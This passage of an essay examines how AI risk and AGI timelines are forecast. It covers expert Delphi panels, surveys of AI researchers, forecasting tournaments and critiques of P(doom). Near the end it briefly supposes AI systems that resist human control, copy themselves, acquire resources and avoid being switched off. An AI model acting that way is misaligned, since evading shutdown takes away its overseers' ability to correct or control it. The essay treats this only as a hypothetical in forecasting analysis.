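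The choice of experts also affects the result. In an earlier study by Murray and others, two panels estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with an AI's help. Lorenz and Fritz report that the panels' average answers to the same questions differed by 16.6 percentage points.

These problems have become more pressing because the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls on companies with the most advanced models to assess risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what these methods are, and that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts.

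### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much broader study in three rounds between September and November 2025. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" countermeasures.

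If 18 catastrophes each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one depends on how the risks are related. If they were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or 15%, so the chance of at least one would be 85%. If either all 18 happened or none did, it would be 10%. The panel's actual averages imply at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone, because the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of any single one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for an overall figure, and they warn readers not to infer a high one because the outcomes are probably correlated.

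Even if the risks overlap, the forecasts are not mild. With eighteen risks at 10% each, an average of 1.8 become catastrophic by 2030, however much they overlap. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 20%, an average of about nine risks would have to become catastrophic whenever any did. Some overlap is built into the categories. For example, a biological weapon made with an AI's help fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. But experts gave probabilities only for risks in their own fields, so no expert had to consider whether the whole set of figures made sense together.

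The definition of catastrophe also pushes the figures up. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so an expert could expect a "catastrophe" from AI-enabled cyberattacks without expecting anyone to die. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. Unlike the bird flu question, many of these questions will be hard to settle even afterwards, because people will disagree about whether AI caused a loss or how badly democracy has been damaged.

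The answer format may have had an effect similar to "fifty-fifty". An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe. The published averages do not show how many people did this, but Saeri and colleagues have released their data, so others can check. Averages are also sensitive to a few high answers. If nine experts say 5% and one says 60%, the average is 10.5%. The experts did disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

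Recruitment probably raised the figures too. The team could track 826 invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys. The remaining participants presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own field. In the bird flu survey, though, the medical experts gave the lower numbers.

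The study's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, wording that presents expert estimates as measurements. The paper more carefully describes the averages as a summary of what experts believe. These averages are more useful for comparing risks to which the same definition applies in the same way than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

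### Language models as stand-in experts

Panels are slow and expensive, so two groups, Murray and colleagues and Lorenz and Fritz, have tried using language models in place of experts. In the cyberattack study, the models gave probabilities close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower and their ranges were narrower.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested five simulated experts on questions with known answers. They gave the experts the scores of various AI systems on cybersecurity benchmarks and had them estimate a missing score. With the two leading models they tried, the average error was about 5 percentage points. But across the benchmarks, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time.

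The simulated experts were not very independent either, so a panel of five is more like one expert answering five times than five separate experts. Personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points at first, and by only 0.5 points after seeing a summary of each other's answers.

A panel of models is cheap to run, so researchers can easily question it again, which helps them find badly worded questions. In the ransomware scenario, the models gave strangely low estimates of the ransom victims pay. Their written reasoning showed that most had included victims who pay nothing in the average. When the researchers reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, most of the gap between the models and the human experts disappeared.

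## What these findings say about AI timeline and risk forecasts

The largest published survey of AI researchers shows how much a question's wording can change a forecast. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked 1,714 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked 774 respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

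Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the gap between the task and occupation forecasts was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. People who have just pictured a machine replacing a surgeon may think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind, much as people judged a cause of car trouble more important when a fault tree spelled it out.

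The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability at fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. For the task question, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the published date is based on both, weighted equally.

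### From three answers to one curve

Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each researcher's three pairs. They then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024) tested these choices in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A gamma curve cannot always pass through all three points. For example, one person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that match every answer exactly, however, barely changed the combined result.

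The choice of average matters more, because a few high answers raise a mean much more than a median. The answers about occupations were skewed this way for 2040 and 2060. For 2080 and 2100 they formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so a combined figure of about 50% describes the views of very few researchers. Adamczewski used medians and merged the task and occupation questions.

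| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median, both questions merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(These are Adamczewski's figures, which put the middle date for occupations slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 2073 date is a compromise between two wordings and is no reason to prefer either. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. The median also produces a narrower spread of dates, which is a drawback because people's ranges are usually too narrow already. Showing how much researchers disagree is a more useful change. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

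The 2023 results are also getting old. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six years, so a new survey could give quite different results. In July 2025, Grace replied to a forum question by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". But early in 2026, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

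### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in tournaments on short-range questions. They made individual forecasts, then argued about them in teams and revised them.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

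Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will check their accuracy for decades. This explanation fits the earlier finding that people struggle to produce reasons against their own answers, and it could apply equally well to stubborn sceptics.

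Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. People who did well at this tended to give lower risk estimates. This doesn't clearly favour the sceptics, because superforecasters did better only because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts with each other for years. Rewarding people for guessing a group's opinion also can't reveal a mistake that the whole group shares.

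### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The biggest surprise was an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
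|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave the olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, though both groups would get a poor Brier score for it (0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters). Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. These odds overstate the evidence because the questions were not independent. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, like the benchmarks in Carlini's exercise.

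By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than was, and the experts were again further off. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

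Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

The institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts and their views on long-term risk. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, so they were a fairly weak test of who understands AI. But the result does mean nobody can yet settle the dispute over AI risk by pointing to the better forecasters.

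The superforecasters' low expectations for AI also explain little of their low estimates of risk. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high.

AI forecasts can be too high as well as too low. In one exercise for 2025, the combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. Shifting every AI forecast a few years earlier would therefore be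 a crude correction.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters every month. The panel, which began with 339 experts, is meant to track views on AI's abilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) collected in April and May 2026. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute's definition of AGI required a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

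Those dates apply only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median probability for that was 80%. An expert with both median views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and reach 50% only in the late 2050s. That 50% date is later than the researchers' 2047 for all tasks in the 2023 survey, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work. The later date does not show that experts have become more cautious, because the panel consists of different people answering a different question.

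The panel's short-range forecasts already look too low. The institute asked about the longest software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert needs. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter soon after that survey closed, though later problems may be harder.

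In May and June 2026, the panel forecast harms from AI, using the tournament's threshold for catastrophe (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. An overall probability would depend on how likely each scenario is, but both figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in the tournament, so they are not evidence that experts have become more worried since then.

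The panel thinks smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70%, so they are not less worried than experts about every AI risk.

### Risks without a track record

Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and an AI catastrophe on this scale has never happened. Waiting until 2100 would hardly help, because the superforecasters gave a 98% chance of no catastrophe by then and the AI experts gave 88%. Reaching 2100 without one would therefore favour the superforecasters by only 1.1 to 1. Getting to 20 to 1 would take about 28 independent risks, each with the same pair of forecasts and none leading to a catastrophe.

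Fischhoff discussed this problem in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his 2005 review of judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* in Issues in Science and Technology. The review covers threats such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and physics experiments that go wrong, but not AI. Fischhoff describes events that could result from an unlikely combination of known processes, when nobody understands the processes well enough to say how unlikely the combination is. A model of such an event relies on judgments about interactions that have never occurred. Fischhoff writes that even a fully rational and well-informed observer "would hardly know what gambles we are taking with our world".

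Past frequencies may not help either. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving had been far more dangerous per mile. Fischhoff doesn't call them irrational, because a reasonable person could have believed at the time that flying had changed and the old statistics no longer applied. People who expect advanced AI to be unlike earlier technologies are making the same kind of claim, and the record of past technologies alone cannot show whether they are right.

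Posner wanted governments to do more about catastrophic risks. Fischhoff agreed that small risks deserve attention because they add up. Perhaps one car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in 100 dies in traffic. But he saw a weakness in the main argument: if nobody knows how large the risks are, nobody can know that society is doing too little about some and too much about others. Economists can't work out the best way to divide money among threats of unknown size, though he thought they could still help frame the choices.

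### Whether to state a number

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues for stating probabilities anyway in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that politicians who hold hearings on AI risk already assume the risk is large enough to matter, so they are relying on a forecast whether or not they state it. Publishing a number gives people something specific to disagree with. Karger compares this with surveys of expected inflation, which economists have tracked for decades. The comparison is imperfect, because inflation forecasters find out much sooner how wrong they were. Karger also admits that researchers do not know how to elicit very low probabilities.

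A decision often depends only on whether a risk is above or below some level. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile if the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 1%. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts should both support it, whichever group is right. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing catastrophic risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But for a measure that is worthwhile only above 5%, such as a very costly pause in AI development, the two groups' medians lead to opposite decisions. Even people who refuse to state a number imply a judgment about whether the risk is above 5% when they support or oppose such a measure.

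Numerical forecasts can also show what people disagree about. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people: a worried group, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and a sceptical group, who put it at about 0.1%. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, the worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, which would have been hard to discover if people had only said they were "worried" or "sceptical".

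Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects that a single probability hides how little an expert knows. ("P(doom)" is the popular name for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) Lohn imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Judging by the visible faces alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one face in six definitely has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6, and the gap between the two numbers comes from ignorance of the hidden faces.

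An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence on both sides, or almost none. Lohn would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Asking both questions would help identify people who say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know", and would make experts consider reasons against their own view.

The numbers Lohn calculates from the answers are less convincing. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If it represents certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3 or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results. Probabilities on short-range questions can be checked against how often the events happen, but these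 numbers can't be checked in the same way, because a Plausibility of 99% can be correct for events that almost never happen. Knowing that a catastrophe has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% also doesn't settle how much a government should spend on preventing it.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that swapping estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He argues that people often make predictions to get attention or build a reputation, which is a reason to distrust some forecasters but does not apply to a tournament that rewards accuracy. A better argument is that an accurate forecast can still omit what people need to know. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form the computers would take. Even a perfect forecast would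 not have warned the company about laptops. Similarly, a government that knows the chance of catastrophe is 5% still doesn't know whether to protect power grids, laboratories or something else, so the reasons behind a forecast may be more useful than the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues suggest using AI forecasts to build scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This works well for cheap preparations. But planners can't prepare fully for everything, and they still have to ask which scenarios are more likely when choosing between expensive preparations.

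### Small harms as evidence about large ones

Harford sees some promise in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of different sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe the smaller disasters, which might provide some evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills 10% of humanity by 2050 at less than 5%.

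Counting small disasters is not enough to estimate the chance of a huge one. A catastrophe that kills 800 million people is 16 million times as deadly as an accident that kills 50. If events become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, the catastrophe is 16 million times rarer than the accident. If they become only three times rarer at each step, it is about 2,700 times rarer. A few decades of small accidents could not reliably show which pattern, if any, holds for the largest disasters.

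Small and large AI disasters may also have different causes. The panel most often expected smaller ones to come from cyberattacks and from errors in critical infrastructure. A run of software failures in power grids would be weak evidence of whether an AI could deliberately resist human control. Small disasters might even make a large one less likely, since some panelists expected them to lead to protective rules.

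Incidents are more informative when they test a step that a catastrophe would require. The institute asked its worried and sceptical groups what they would think if an independent evaluator concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at only about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. They thought the finding so unlikely that they did not expect to change their minds. Even the answer to the most useful short-range question the institute found would, on average, close only about one point of the 25-point gap between the groups by 2030.
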